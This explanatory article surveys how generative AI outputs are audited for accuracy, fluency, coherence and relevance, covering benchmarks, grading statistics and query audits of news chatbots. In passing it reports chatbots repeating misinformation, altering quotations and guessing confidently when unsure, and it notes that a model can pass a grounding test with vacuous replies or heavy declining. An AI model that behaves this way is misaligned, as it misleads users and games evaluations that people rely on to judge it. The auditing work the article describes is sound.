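# Algorithmic auditing of generative AI: what it can verify about the accuracy, fluency, coherence and relevance of outputs

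## What an audit of generated text examines

An algorithmic audit is a structured test of an automated system against stated criteria, with results reported to someone other than the system's builders. Generative AI systems produce content such as text, images, audio or code. Most that produce text use a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue the text it receives, called the prompt. An audit of generated text examines the output, such as an answer, a summary or a report. Four qualities of the output matter to almost every reader: accuracy (whether the claims are true), fluency (whether the sentences read naturally), coherence (whether the sentences connect into an ordered whole) and relevance (whether the text gives what the question called for).

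Definitions of an audit differ on how independent the auditor must be and whether an audit must end in a verdict. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, describe structured and independent assessments of how well a system's design, properties or impact meets applicable standards, regulations and norms. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is stricter and requires formal access to the system and a stated outcome such as pass or fail. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) credits journalists, academics and non-profit groups with exposing weaknesses in AI systems, but says this work does not conventionally count as auditing. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, count journalists and non-profits as auditors. Their definition is more useful for generated text because the narrower one would exclude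 much of the public evidence on chatbots, which comes from outsiders who had no agreement with the developer.

### Who conducts an audit

Developers do most of the testing of unreleased and proprietary systems themselves and choose which results to publish, as Casper, Kolt and colleagues observed in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). In *Teaching Parrots to See Red* (2025), Shieh and Monroe-White reviewed ten such self-audits from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They found 23 separate evaluations of social bias, 14 of which used public benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule).

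A customer, such as a public body buying an AI system, may audit a product to see whether it meets the terms of a contract. A regulator may examine a product before it reaches the market, as the US Food and Drug Administration can with a medical AI tool. Academic researchers audit from outside. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) cites an audit of face-analysis systems that revealed far higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Journalists and fact-checkers also audit chatbots from outside. In August 2026 the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had repeated misinformation when its staff asked about fake images and false claims then circulating online. Some did so even after Full Fact had published articles on those claims.

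The usual labels for these auditors are not used consistently. In *Outsider Oversight*, a "second-party" auditor is the customer or someone the customer hires, but *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses the same term for a contractor working for the developer. Knowing who paid for an audit is therefore more useful to a reader than knowing the auditor's label.

### The layer and the level of access

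Mökander and colleagues divide the auditing of generative AI into three layers. A governance audit examines the company that builds the model, including its procedures, lines of accountability and quality management. A model audit examines the model's capabilities and limits after its initial training, before anyone adapts it to a product. An application audit examines a product built on the model and continues while the product is in use.

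Auditors test outputs at the model and application layers, and the same question can give different results in each. A chatbot may add hidden instructions, a search tool and filters to its model, so an error in its answer may come from a bad web page that the search tool found. In a governance audit, the auditor can establish, without reading any outputs, whether the company tests them and what it does about failures.

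What an auditor can test also depends on what the auditor can reach:

- Black-box access lets the auditor send prompts and read outputs, and nothing more.
- Access to token probabilities, one form of "grey-box" access, also shows how likely the model rated each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as it wrote.
- Access to weights and activations, or "white-box" access, opens up the numbers that training fixed in the model and the numbers that the model computes while it processes a given prompt.
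- Access to documents, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box", covers such things as training data, source code and the findings of internal tests.

How much access an audit needs is disputed. Cen and Alur compare an auditor with only black-box access to someone allowed to crash-test a car, and an auditor who has the model's weights to someone also allowed to inspect every component.

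In practice, access depends on the auditor's position. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, associate internal teams with white-box access, regulators with access between grey-box and white-box, and outside researchers, civil society and users with black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), however, treats a regulator who arrives after an incident as the typical black-box investigator, since deeper access requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise finds that outsiders' access to the most advanced systems depends on the developer's discretion.

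A company that deploys another firm's model usually cannot see the weights, but it has the logs, the hidden instructions and the documents that its product searches. It can read what real users asked and what they received, while an outside researcher can only simulate those exchanges.

### The four qualities

Research on automatic scoring still leans on one set of definitions and one set of human ratings. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, took 100 news articles at random from a standard collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories and gathered the summaries that 16 systems had produced for each, 1,600 in all. Three experts, all of whom had written papers on summarization, and five crowd workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

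- *Coherence* is the quality of all the sentences together. A summary should "build from sentence to sentence" and not be a heap of related information.
- *Consistency* is factual agreement with the article. The summary may contain only statements that follow from it, and raters deducted points for invented facts.
- *Fluency* is the quality of the individual sentences, which should be free of formatting problems, capitalization errors and obvious faults of grammar.
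- *Relevance* is the selection of important content. Raters deducted points for repetition and excess.

The raters saw the article beside groups of five summaries, one of which was a human-written reference. The systems date from 2017 to 2019, so their mistakes are cruder than those of current models and illustrate the criteria clearly. In one summary of a story about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace, the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it an average of 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. They gave another summary of the same story 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, because it had the facts right but contained the phrase "camera camera camera".

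The four qualities can come apart just as cleanly in answers to a question. Suppose someone asks a chatbot why the Moon changes shape over a month, and receives one of these replies:

1. "The Earth's shadow falls on the Moon and hides part of it. As the Moon moves round the Earth, the shadow covers more of it and then less."
2. "The Sun light always half of Moon. When Moon go round the Earth, we sees more of the lit half and then less of them."
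3. "That is why it looks like a crescent one week and a full disc another. The Sun always lights half of the Moon. From the Earth we therefore see more of the lit half at some times than at others. The Moon travels round the Earth about once a month."
4. "The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres from the Earth. At that distance its light takes a little over a second to reach us."

Reply 1 is fluent, coherent and relevant, but it is false because the Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses, not the monthly phases. Reply 2 gives the right explanation in the right order but fails on fluency. Every sentence in reply 3 is true, grammatical and relevant, but the reply fails on coherence because it puts the conclusion first and the cause last. Reply 4 is correct and well written but doesn't answer the question. All four might receive the same overall score, though each needs a different correction.

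SummEval's "consistency" measures accuracy relative to a source, not truth about the world. If a user asks for a summary of an old schoolbook page that gives the Earth's shadow as the cause, reply 1 becomes fully consistent, and a summary that gives the real cause becomes inconsistent because the page does not support it. In SummEval's ratings, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of each article scored 4.98 out of 5 for consistency, and it would have scored as well if the articles had been wrong. The human-written reference summaries scored only 4.47, partly because they contained links and teasers for other stories that were absent from the article. An auditor can check consistency using only the two texts, but to check truth they need evidence from elsewhere and have to decide which evidence to trust.

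### One output and many

Verifying one output means checking its claims against evidence, and the result applies only to that output. To estimate how often a chatbot is wrong, an auditor has to draw a sample of questions, grade each answer and report the share that fails. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore treat auditing as a statistical problem, in which the auditor estimates the risk that a system breaks a stated requirement.

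An estimated failure rate becomes more precise as the auditor samples more answers. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the failure rate in the sample and n is the number of answers. If 20 out of 100 answers fail, the estimated range for the true rate is about 12% to 28%. If 20% of 1,600 answers fail, the range narrows to about 18% to 22%. Both ranges assume that the questions are a random draw from those the auditor wants to describe, which is seldom true of a list written by hand.

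Cen and Alur propose running an audit as a hypothesis test, and liken the starting assumption to a legal presumption. Suppose a standard allows at most 10% wrong answers and the auditor presumes that the system complies. If 20 or more of 100 answers are wrong, the auditor can reject that presumption, because a system with a true error rate of exactly 10% would produce that many failures in only about one in 500 such audits. Fourteen failures would prove little, because the same system would produce at least that many in about one in eight audits. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn the presumption, so presuming that the system fails the standard would shift the burden to the developer.

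### Reliability, validity and agreement

Every such rate depends on grades, which can lack reliability or validity. Reliability is how far repeated measurements, or several raters, agree. Validity is how far a measurement captures the quality it is named after. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applied these ideas from measurement theory to software that scores text, using SummEval as its test case.

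A measurement can be reliable without being valid. Counting the words in a summary gives the same number every time, so it is perfectly reliable. But when Fabbri and colleagues ranked systems by summary length and by expert coherence scores, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.03, which is close to zero. An unreliable measurement, however, cannot be very valid, because much of each score is noise.

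Researchers use a few standard statistics to express agreement between raters, or between a person and a program:

| Statistic | What it compares | 1 | 0 | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Whether two sets of scores rise and fall together (Pearson), or put items in the same order (Kendall's tau, Spearman's rho) | Perfect match in pattern or order | No such relation | One tends to rise as the other falls |
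| Cohen's kappa | How often two raters choose the same category, corrected for chance | Full agreement | As much agreement as chance would give | Less agreement than chance |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How far any number of raters differ, corrected for chance; on ordered scales large gaps count for more | Full agreement | As much agreement as chance would give | Systematic disagreement |

The correction for chance matters most when nearly all items deserve the same grade. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* that the experts' median fluency score was 5 for 86% of the SummEval summaries. A rater who gave every summary a 5 without reading it would match the experts 86% of the time. Kappa removes this advantage with the formula (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Two raters who each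 passed 90% of answers at random would agree on 82% of them, so if two actual raters with the same pass rates agree on 90%, their kappa is only 0.44. Alpha makes a similar correction with the formula 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Correlation can also be positive when alpha is negative. Haldar and colleagues had Gemma 3, an open model from Google, score the same summaries for fluency. Its scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.25 with the experts' and an alpha of −0.38. The model tended to rank better-written summaries above worse ones, but usually gave them lower scores than the experts did. An auditor could make some use of those scores to rank summaries, but not to report what share of them reads well.

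High agreement does not prove validity either. Among SummEval's experts, alpha was 0.41 after the first round of rating and 0.71 after a second, in which they rechecked scores more than two points apart and could see each other's scores. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged that this might pull scores towards the average, and asked the experts to stay critical. The rise probably reflects both corrected mistakes and some convergence, but alpha does not distinguish between them. The crowd workers, who had no second round, often scored the same summaries quite differently.

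Auditors disagree about how best to check accuracy, fluency, coherence and relevance. Many ask questions with known answers and measure accuracy by counting matches with an answer key. Journalists and fact-checkers tend to question deployed chatbots as the public does, because people use the whole product rather than the underlying model alone. Some researchers ask the same question many times, or in many wordings, and treat conflicting answers as a sign that the system is unreliable. Developers of automatic metrics argue that software, including a second language model acting as judge, can score fluency, coherence and relevance on far more text than people could read. Others argue that auditors must examine the model's internal activations, which may hold information that the outputs do not reveal.

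## The view that accuracy can be checked against known answers

An auditor who knows the answer to a question can compare a system's reply with it and mark the reply right or wrong. A benchmark applies this check to hundreds or thousands of questions. Anyone who has the questions, the answer key and the scoring rule can repeat the audit with only black-box access.

Supporters of benchmarks point out that they are repeatable and quick to run. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 factual questions to 36 models. They ran some of the models ten times, and the scores varied so little that they settled on a single run for each model. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, whose 4,326 questions and answers are all short so that the test is fast.

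Benchmarks also let auditors compare systems, because every model receives the same questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Jackson and colleagues' test, covered 86 models when it launched in October 2026. Auditors can also hold tools constant. The search test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of four benchmarks from Google, gave every model the same search engine.

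Critics can dispute one item without rejecting the whole audit. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google did this with OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark. A model had answered that 2,111,532 people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the original rules marked it wrong because the key had 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues changed the key to accept anything within 5%, and corrected or removed other questions whose sources conflicted. Such disputes depend on good records. According to Google's *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle*, benchmarks built on the platform store each model's exact outputs so that others can audit the results.

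### Grading a short answer

Multiple choice is the simplest format. MMLU-Pro, one of the tests Artificial Analysis runs, has 12,000 graduate-level questions with ten options each. A program compares the model's chosen letter with the answer key, so the grading involves no judgement. Random guessing would score about 10%. A high score shows that a model can recognise the right answer, which is easier than producing it unprompted.

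Exact-match tests offer no answer options and count a response as correct only if it matches the key. Each of the 30 problems in the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination has a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer, so a random guess succeeds about once in a thousand tries. The method is unreliable when there are several ways to write a correct answer. A program that compares characters would reject "sasha and malia obama" if the key had "Malia Obama and Sasha Obama".

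For questions like this, auditors grade by meaning and usually have a second language model do it. In SimpleQA Verified the grading model receives the question, the key, the reply and about 1,100 words of instructions. It returns one of three grades: correct, incorrect or not attempted. The instructions from Haas and colleagues illustrate the grades with replies to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children:

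- A reply that most people would say Malia and Sasha, but that the model isn't sure, is correct because it commits to the right answer.
- "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect because the third name contradicts the key.
- A reply that offers three possible pairs of names without choosing one is not attempted, even though one pair is right. Otherwise a model could score by listing guesses.

To be graded correct, counts up to 50 must be exact, most quantities up to 10,000 must be within about 1%, and larger ones within about 5%. The grading model ignores capitalization, punctuation, grammar and order, so a "correct" grade does not show whether an answer is fluent.

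Some benchmarks add a fourth grade. Jackson and colleagues asked for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton, and they graded "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. Cheng and colleagues added "unknown" for replies that the grading model cannot match or fail to match to the key. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro grade every reply three times and averaged the results. A panel of models from Google, OpenAI and xAI produced the same ranking, which supports the ranking but does not show that the individual grades were right.

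### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A single grade suits a one-line answer better than a page of text, which may contain ten true claims and two false ones. Sewon Min and colleagues proposed a solution in 2023 with FActScore, which many later methods adapt. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, describe how it works:

1. Someone, usually a language model, splits the text into single claims. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes" contains three: the place, the year and the prizes.
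2. A person or a model compares each claim with a reference text, such as a Wikipedia article.
3. The score is the share of claims that the reference supports. If the sentence about Curie gave the year as 1876, it would score two out of three instead of zero.

This score gives full marks to a reply consisting of one safe claim, and it counts a true claim against the model if the reference doesn't mention it. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses the first problem by also scoring whether the reply contains enough supported claims, and the second by looking up each claim with a search engine. Later versions include OpenFActScore (2025), which is open-source, and VeriFastScore (2025), which is designed to run faster.

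The choice of method can change the result a great deal. *FactBench* (2024) applied four claim-checking methods to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on the same prompts. GPT-4o scored 57% with FActScore, 67% with SAFE, 76% with the benchmark's own method and 87% with Factcheck-GPT. Two claim-based scores are therefore comparable only if the same method produced both.

### CitizenQuery-UK

Majithia and colleagues adapted claim-by-claim checking to questions about British public services. They collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the UK government's website. Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, then wrote questions and expected answers from each page, imitating how people ask for advice on online forums. The resulting benchmark, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 question-and-answer pairs on subjects such as benefits, tax, immigration and childcare. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs.

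Eleven models then answered some of the questions: 500 each for four OpenAI models and 7,355 each for the rest. The scoring had four steps:

1. A small classifier decided whether the model had declined to answer. Refusals and admissions of ignorance counted as declining, and so did a reply that corrected a mistaken assumption without answering the question. An answer with a disclaimer did not.
2. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, split the reply into claims. It had already split the expected answer into facts.
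3. The same model marked each claim as supported if the expected answer backed it up.
4. A formula turned the counts into a factuality score and a verbosity score.

If a reply makes *C* claims, *S* of them are supported, and the expected answer contains *K* facts, then:

- precision = *S* / *C*
- recall = *S* / *K*, up to a maximum of 1
- factuality = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
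- verbosity = *C* − *K*

Factuality is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either one is low. If the expected answer has 10 facts and the reply makes 15 claims, of which 12 are supported, then precision is 0.80, recall is 1, factuality is 0.89 and verbosity is +5.

When the models saw no sample answers, average factuality ranged from 0.75 for Moonshot's open model Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model's median was higher than its average because most replies were good and a minority were very poor. No model declined more than 1.4% of the questions. Replies made on average 5 to 17 more claims than the expected answers, depending on the model. When shown three sample answers, six models gave briefer replies, but factuality fell for five of those six.

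The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation that took part in the study, has published some of the models' errors. Llama 3.1 8B told a user that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland, where it is not. An average of 0.8 understates how much these errors matter to the person asking.

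The factuality scores compare each reply with an answer that a model wrote from one gov.uk page, so a claim that is true according to another page can count as unsupported. The formula also probably scores long replies too highly, because it counts supported claims rather than the separate facts they cover. Claude Haiku 4.5's replies averaged nearly 17 more claims than the expected answers and still scored 0.87. If an expected answer had 10 facts, a reply with 17 more claims would need about 20 supported claims to reach that score. Either the replies restated or subdivided the same facts, or the grading model accepted claims that were not in the expected answer.

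### Checking an answer against a supplied source

When a user supplies a document, the auditor can measure how consistent the output is with it, as the SummEval raters did with news articles.

FACTS Grounding, one of the four benchmarks that Cheng and colleagues describe, works this way. People wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens in fields such as finance, medicine and law, and instructed the model to use only the document. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, then check whether the document supports every claim in the reply. One unsupported claim fails the whole reply, so a reply with 19 supported claims and one unsupported claim would score zero, compared with 95% under FActScore.

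A model could pass such a test by saying almost nothing. One sample request was for the main reasons a company's revenue had fallen in the third quarter, and the reply was that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document supports this statement, but the reply gives no reasons. The judges therefore also fail replies that do not address the request, so a low score may reflect poor relevance as well as poor consistency.

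On 320 replies that people had also graded, the judges Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 matched the human grade 76% and 72% of the time, respectively. A judge that passed every reply would have matched it about 79% of the time. Cheng and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 because they were better than the alternatives at identifying the replies that deserved to fail.

For questions about images, the FACTS suite checks replies against a human-written list of facts instead of a document. A reply passes only if it covers the essential facts and does not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 65% of its replies and covered the essential facts in 60%, but did both in only 44%. An auditor who checked only for contradictions, or only for coverage, would have missed many of the failures.

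The same approach is now used for professional work. Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark, built with the legal AI company Harvey, in which three judges grade each document against a list of criteria and check it against the source files. A document gets no credit if it contains a material fabrication, even if it meets every criterion.

### Scoring a model that may decline to answer

Suppose two models each receive 100 questions. Model A gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and declines 10. Model B gets 84 right and 16 wrong, and declines none. Which is better depends on the scoring rule:

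| Score | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers / all questions | 80% | 84% |
| Accuracy when attempted | Right answers / questions attempted | 89% | 84% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of the two scores above | 84.2 | 84.0 |
| Net score | 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions | 70 | 68 |
| Hallucination rate | Wrong answers / questions not answered correctly | 50% | 100% |

B leads on accuracy, but A leads if each wrong answer loses a point. If a wrong answer loses *p* points, A scores 80 − 10*p* and B scores 84 − 16*p*, so A leads whenever *p* is more than two-thirds. The right value of *p* depends on the use. It can be small for a pub quiz, but should be larger for questions about drug doses, where a wrong answer can be far worse than none.

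The penalty also determines when a model should guess. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, answering gains *q* − *p*(1 − *q*) points on average, so it should answer only when *q* is above *p*/(1 + *p*). This threshold is 50% with a penalty of one point and 75% with a penalty of three. With no penalty, guessing raises the expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. Jackson and colleagues cite Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025), who argue that benchmarks without a penalty have encouraged models to answer confidently when they are unsure.

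These differences affect how models rank. In the FACTS test of recall without search, OpenAI's o3 had an accuracy of 57.0% and GPT-5 had 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined 13% of the questions, compared with 2% for o3, and had the higher F1 score, 59.7 to 57.6. Jackson and colleagues use the net score. In their 2025 results, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and Claude 4.1 Opus got 36%. Claude came first with a net score of 4.8, while GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81% implies a net score of about −10. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model declining every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth out of 36.

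How often a model declines to answer depends heavily on its instructions. Jackson and colleagues tell models to answer only if they are confident. Epoch AI, a research institute, does its own run of the SimpleQA Verified benchmark, and since August 2026 its prompt has told models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Across the models that Epoch AI retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. Telling models to guess better measures what they know, while telling them to hold back tests whether they recognise what they don't know. Users who give neither instruction may see a different error rate from either test.

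### Scores in 2026

Scores on these benchmarks have risen quickly. The table gives the leading scores, including two from March 2026 that The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported for the FACTS suite.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Leading model | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall, with a penalty for errors | Claude Fable 5.2 | Net score 67 (accuracy 79%) | Late 2026 |
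| FACTS Search | Answers found with a search tool | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86% | March 2026 |
| FACTS Parametric | Recall without search | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 79% | March 2026 |
| CitizenQuery-UK | UK government information | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Average factuality 0.87 | February 2026 |
| FACTS Grounding | Consistency with a document | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | December 2025 |
| FACTS Multimodal | Answers about images | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | December 2025 |
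| SimpleQA Verified | Recall without search | Gemini 2.5 Pro | F1 of 55.6 | September 2025 |

On AA-Omniscience, the best net score rose from 4.8 to 67 in about a year, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, judging by its two scores. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, with 8%. A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer most of the questions it doesn't know, so a low rate doesn't prove wide knowledge.

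The builders of the benchmarks behind the four recall and search scores chose hard questions, so the scores do not estimate how often a model is right in ordinary use. For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open models had all got wrong. Haas and colleagues found that models scored almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified once they could use tools such as web search. The 55.6 in the table measures one model's unaided recall, but many people use chatbots that can search.

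### Proofs and code that a program can check

Some outputs need no answer key because a program can check them directly. The proof assistant Lean, for example, checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics manuscripts written by AI. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) reports that about 42% of the manuscripts' main results came with formal versions in Lean.

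When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. This is a stronger result than a benchmark can give, because it covers every case of the theorem and does not depend on a sample or a grader's opinion. But it does not establish that the formal statement is the one the author meant. Someone, often an AI model, has to translate the author's words into Lean, and the proof is checked only after that translation. Eigner and colleagues give several examples of how the meaning can change, drawn from work by Alexander Bastounis and colleagues:

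- A formal estimate used *m* + 5 derivatives where the original had *m* + 4.
- If the translator reads "odd" as "prime", the result is a different statement that Lean can still process.
- Lean assigns the value 0 to the greatest lower bound of an empty set of real numbers, which ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. A formal statement can therefore appear to describe a number that does not exist.

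Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no AI translator can be faithful on every input, and that no algorithm can always detect an unfaithful translation. Eigner and colleagues conclude that a person has to judge whether some translations are faithful. They recommend settling the wording of each claim before checking it, then translating the formal statement back into plain language and comparing the two. An auditor can also change one assumption at a time and rerun the check. If the proof still passes without an assumption that the author considers essential, the formal version may not state the author's theorem. Agreement between several AI models does not show that a translation is faithful, because they may all have mistranslated the claim in the same way.

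Tests for computer code give a weaker guarantee. They show only that a program behaved as expected in the cases tested, so it may still fail in others. Eigner and colleagues note that when researchers made the tests in one standard coding benchmark more thorough, a substantial share of the solutions that had passed turned out to be wrong. Partly for this reason, some newer benchmarks set a broader standard. FrontierCode 2.0, which Artificial Analysis also runs, grades 132 coding tasks on whether the project's maintainers would accept the change.

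A check can also confirm every number in a report and still miss an error in how the numbers are compared. Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, imagine an AI agent that reports a score of 58.1 for its new method against 52.3 for an older one. Both numbers are correct, but they come from different versions of the test data, so they don't support the claimed improvement. Rerunning the new method would take about 40 minutes of computing and only confirm the 58.1, while comparing the two settings files would reveal the mistake in about three seconds. Claim-by-claim checking has the same weakness if the auditor checks each figure but not the comparison between them.

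### Settled questions only

Checking against known answers works only for questions with settled answers, and benchmark builders select for them. Cheng and colleagues told their annotators to mark an answer as inaccurate if sources disagreed about the topic. For the search test, they kept a question only if three people agreed that its answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. Government rules change more often than that, and Majithia and colleagues expect their answer key to go out of date unless they keep updating it.

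Short factual questions also leave out much of what people ask for. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* leaves open whether a model that improves on short answers also becomes more accurate in long ones. A benchmark cannot check a claim about this morning's news, or an answer to a question on which experts disagree, until someone has established an answer to compare it with. Formal proofs are a partial exception. Lean can confirm a theorem that nobody had proved before, but a person still has to decide whether it is the theorem they wanted.

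## The view that deployed chatbots must be questioned as the public uses them

Benchmarks test a model under conditions the tester chooses, but the public uses the whole product, including its search tool and hidden instructions. Journalists, fact-checkers and some academics therefore argue that auditors should ask the product ordinary questions and grade its answers.

A chatbot's accuracy can depend heavily on its search tool. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked chatbots about events that the BBC had usually reported within the previous day. On each day's 25 questions from the BBC's US and Canada service, xAI's Grok 4 made an average of 0.8 errors with web search and 12.2 without it. Turning search off lowered the models' accuracy by between 31 and 46 percentage points, so a test of the models alone would have greatly underestimated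 the accuracy of the products.

Outsiders cannot easily rebuild a product from its parts either. Of the five most advanced systems in the study, only Grok and Claude had default hidden instructions that their developers had published in quotable form. Legal and commercial arrangements also affect which pages a search tool can use. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from copying its pages without permission, and companies that comply must find the same facts elsewhere. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none.

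Results for one type of product may not apply to another. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

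### How a query audit works

A query audit puts the same questions to one or more products and grades the answers. It needs only black-box access and has six steps:

1. Choose the questions. They can come from the public, from the day's news or from false claims in circulation.
2. Fix the wording. Every product should get the same words, because a hint in the question can change the answer. Full Fact's reporters write a neutral question that a reader might reasonably ask.
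3. Fix the date, place and account. Search results vary by location, free and paid versions may run different models, and a logged-in user's earlier chats may influence the answer.
4. Collect the answers. The auditor questions all the products at about the same time, so that none benefits from later news, and saves the full text with its links. Refusals and failed requests need a separate count.
5. Have the answers graded. People or models compare each answer with written criteria and, where possible, with a reference answer.
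6. Publish the material. Other people can check the grades only if they have the questions, the answers and the grading rules.

### The EBU and BBC study

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a query audit led by the BBC. Its report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), describes how 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audiences and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The broadcasters collected the answers in late May and early June.

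Journalists graded more than 3,000 answers, some of them to extra questions on local issues. The main results use the 2,709 graded answers to the 30 shared questions. The journalists recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues on each of five criteria:

- Accuracy covers facts such as names, dates and numbers, and whether direct quotes match their source.
- Sourcing covers whether the cited pages support the claims.
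- The criterion on opinion and fact covers whether the answer makes clear which is which.
- Editorialization covers any slant that the assistant adds to its source.
- Context covers whether a non-expert gets enough information to understand the answer.

The journalists found at least one significant issue, meaning something that could materially mislead the user, in 45% of the answers. They found serious sourcing problems in 31%, major accuracy problems in 20% and serious gaps in context in 14%. A quarter of all the answers therefore had a significant issue but no major accuracy problem.

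Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%. But all four had significant accuracy problems at similar rates, between 18% and 22%. Gemini's overall rate was higher because 72% of its answers had serious sourcing problems, three times the rate of ChatGPT, the next worst.

The wording of the questions may have raised the sourcing figures. Each question began with a request such as "Use DW sources where possible", naming the broadcaster that was asking. Few members of the public would add such a request, and it gave the assistants another instruction they could fail to follow.

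Many of the accuracy problems involved outdated information. Pope Francis had died in April 2025, but in late May ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each told at least one broadcaster that he was still pope. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Assistants also altered quotations. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had a significant problem with them. In a story about a refuse workers' strike, a union leader had said that members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts", but Perplexity quoted this as "drastic pay reductions". The new wording reads well, so only a comparison with the source would reveal the change.

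### Tone and relevance in the EBU's toolkit

The five criteria did not include fluency, coherence or relevance. The EBU sorted the failures in more detail in a companion document, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), where problems with these three qualities appear under other headings:

| Quality | Where the toolkit puts failures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | A heading of its own with eight types of failure, and another for direct quotes |
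| Relevance | Under "providing context", as irrelevant or off-topic information or responses |
| Coherence | No heading; the nearest entries, faulty logic and confused chronology, come under accuracy |
| Fluency | No heading; the nearest entries, inappropriate language, inappropriate tone and over-confident tone, are "operational issues" |

The EBU uses "operational issues" for problems with how assistants perform in general rather than with specific answers, so it has no figure for the share of answers that were badly written. The 14% figure for context also does not show how many answers were off topic, because the same criterion covers missing facts and viewpoints.

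Some of the examples show how broad these headings are. The Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity replied that one website had no information on the subject and that, according to this website, he had therefore not made one. The EBU classed this as an accuracy failure, though both halves of the answer are clear and the mistake is in inferring the second from the first. When Radio France asked the same question, Gemini quoted a lewd joke from a satirical radio segment. The EBU judged the tone inappropriate and also faulted the answer for presenting satire as fact.

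Several broadcasters considered good writing part of the problem. GPB's staff complained that ChatGPT and Gemini produced answers that "read like polished news articles" while concealing weak sourcing and bias. The assistants also refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the full set.

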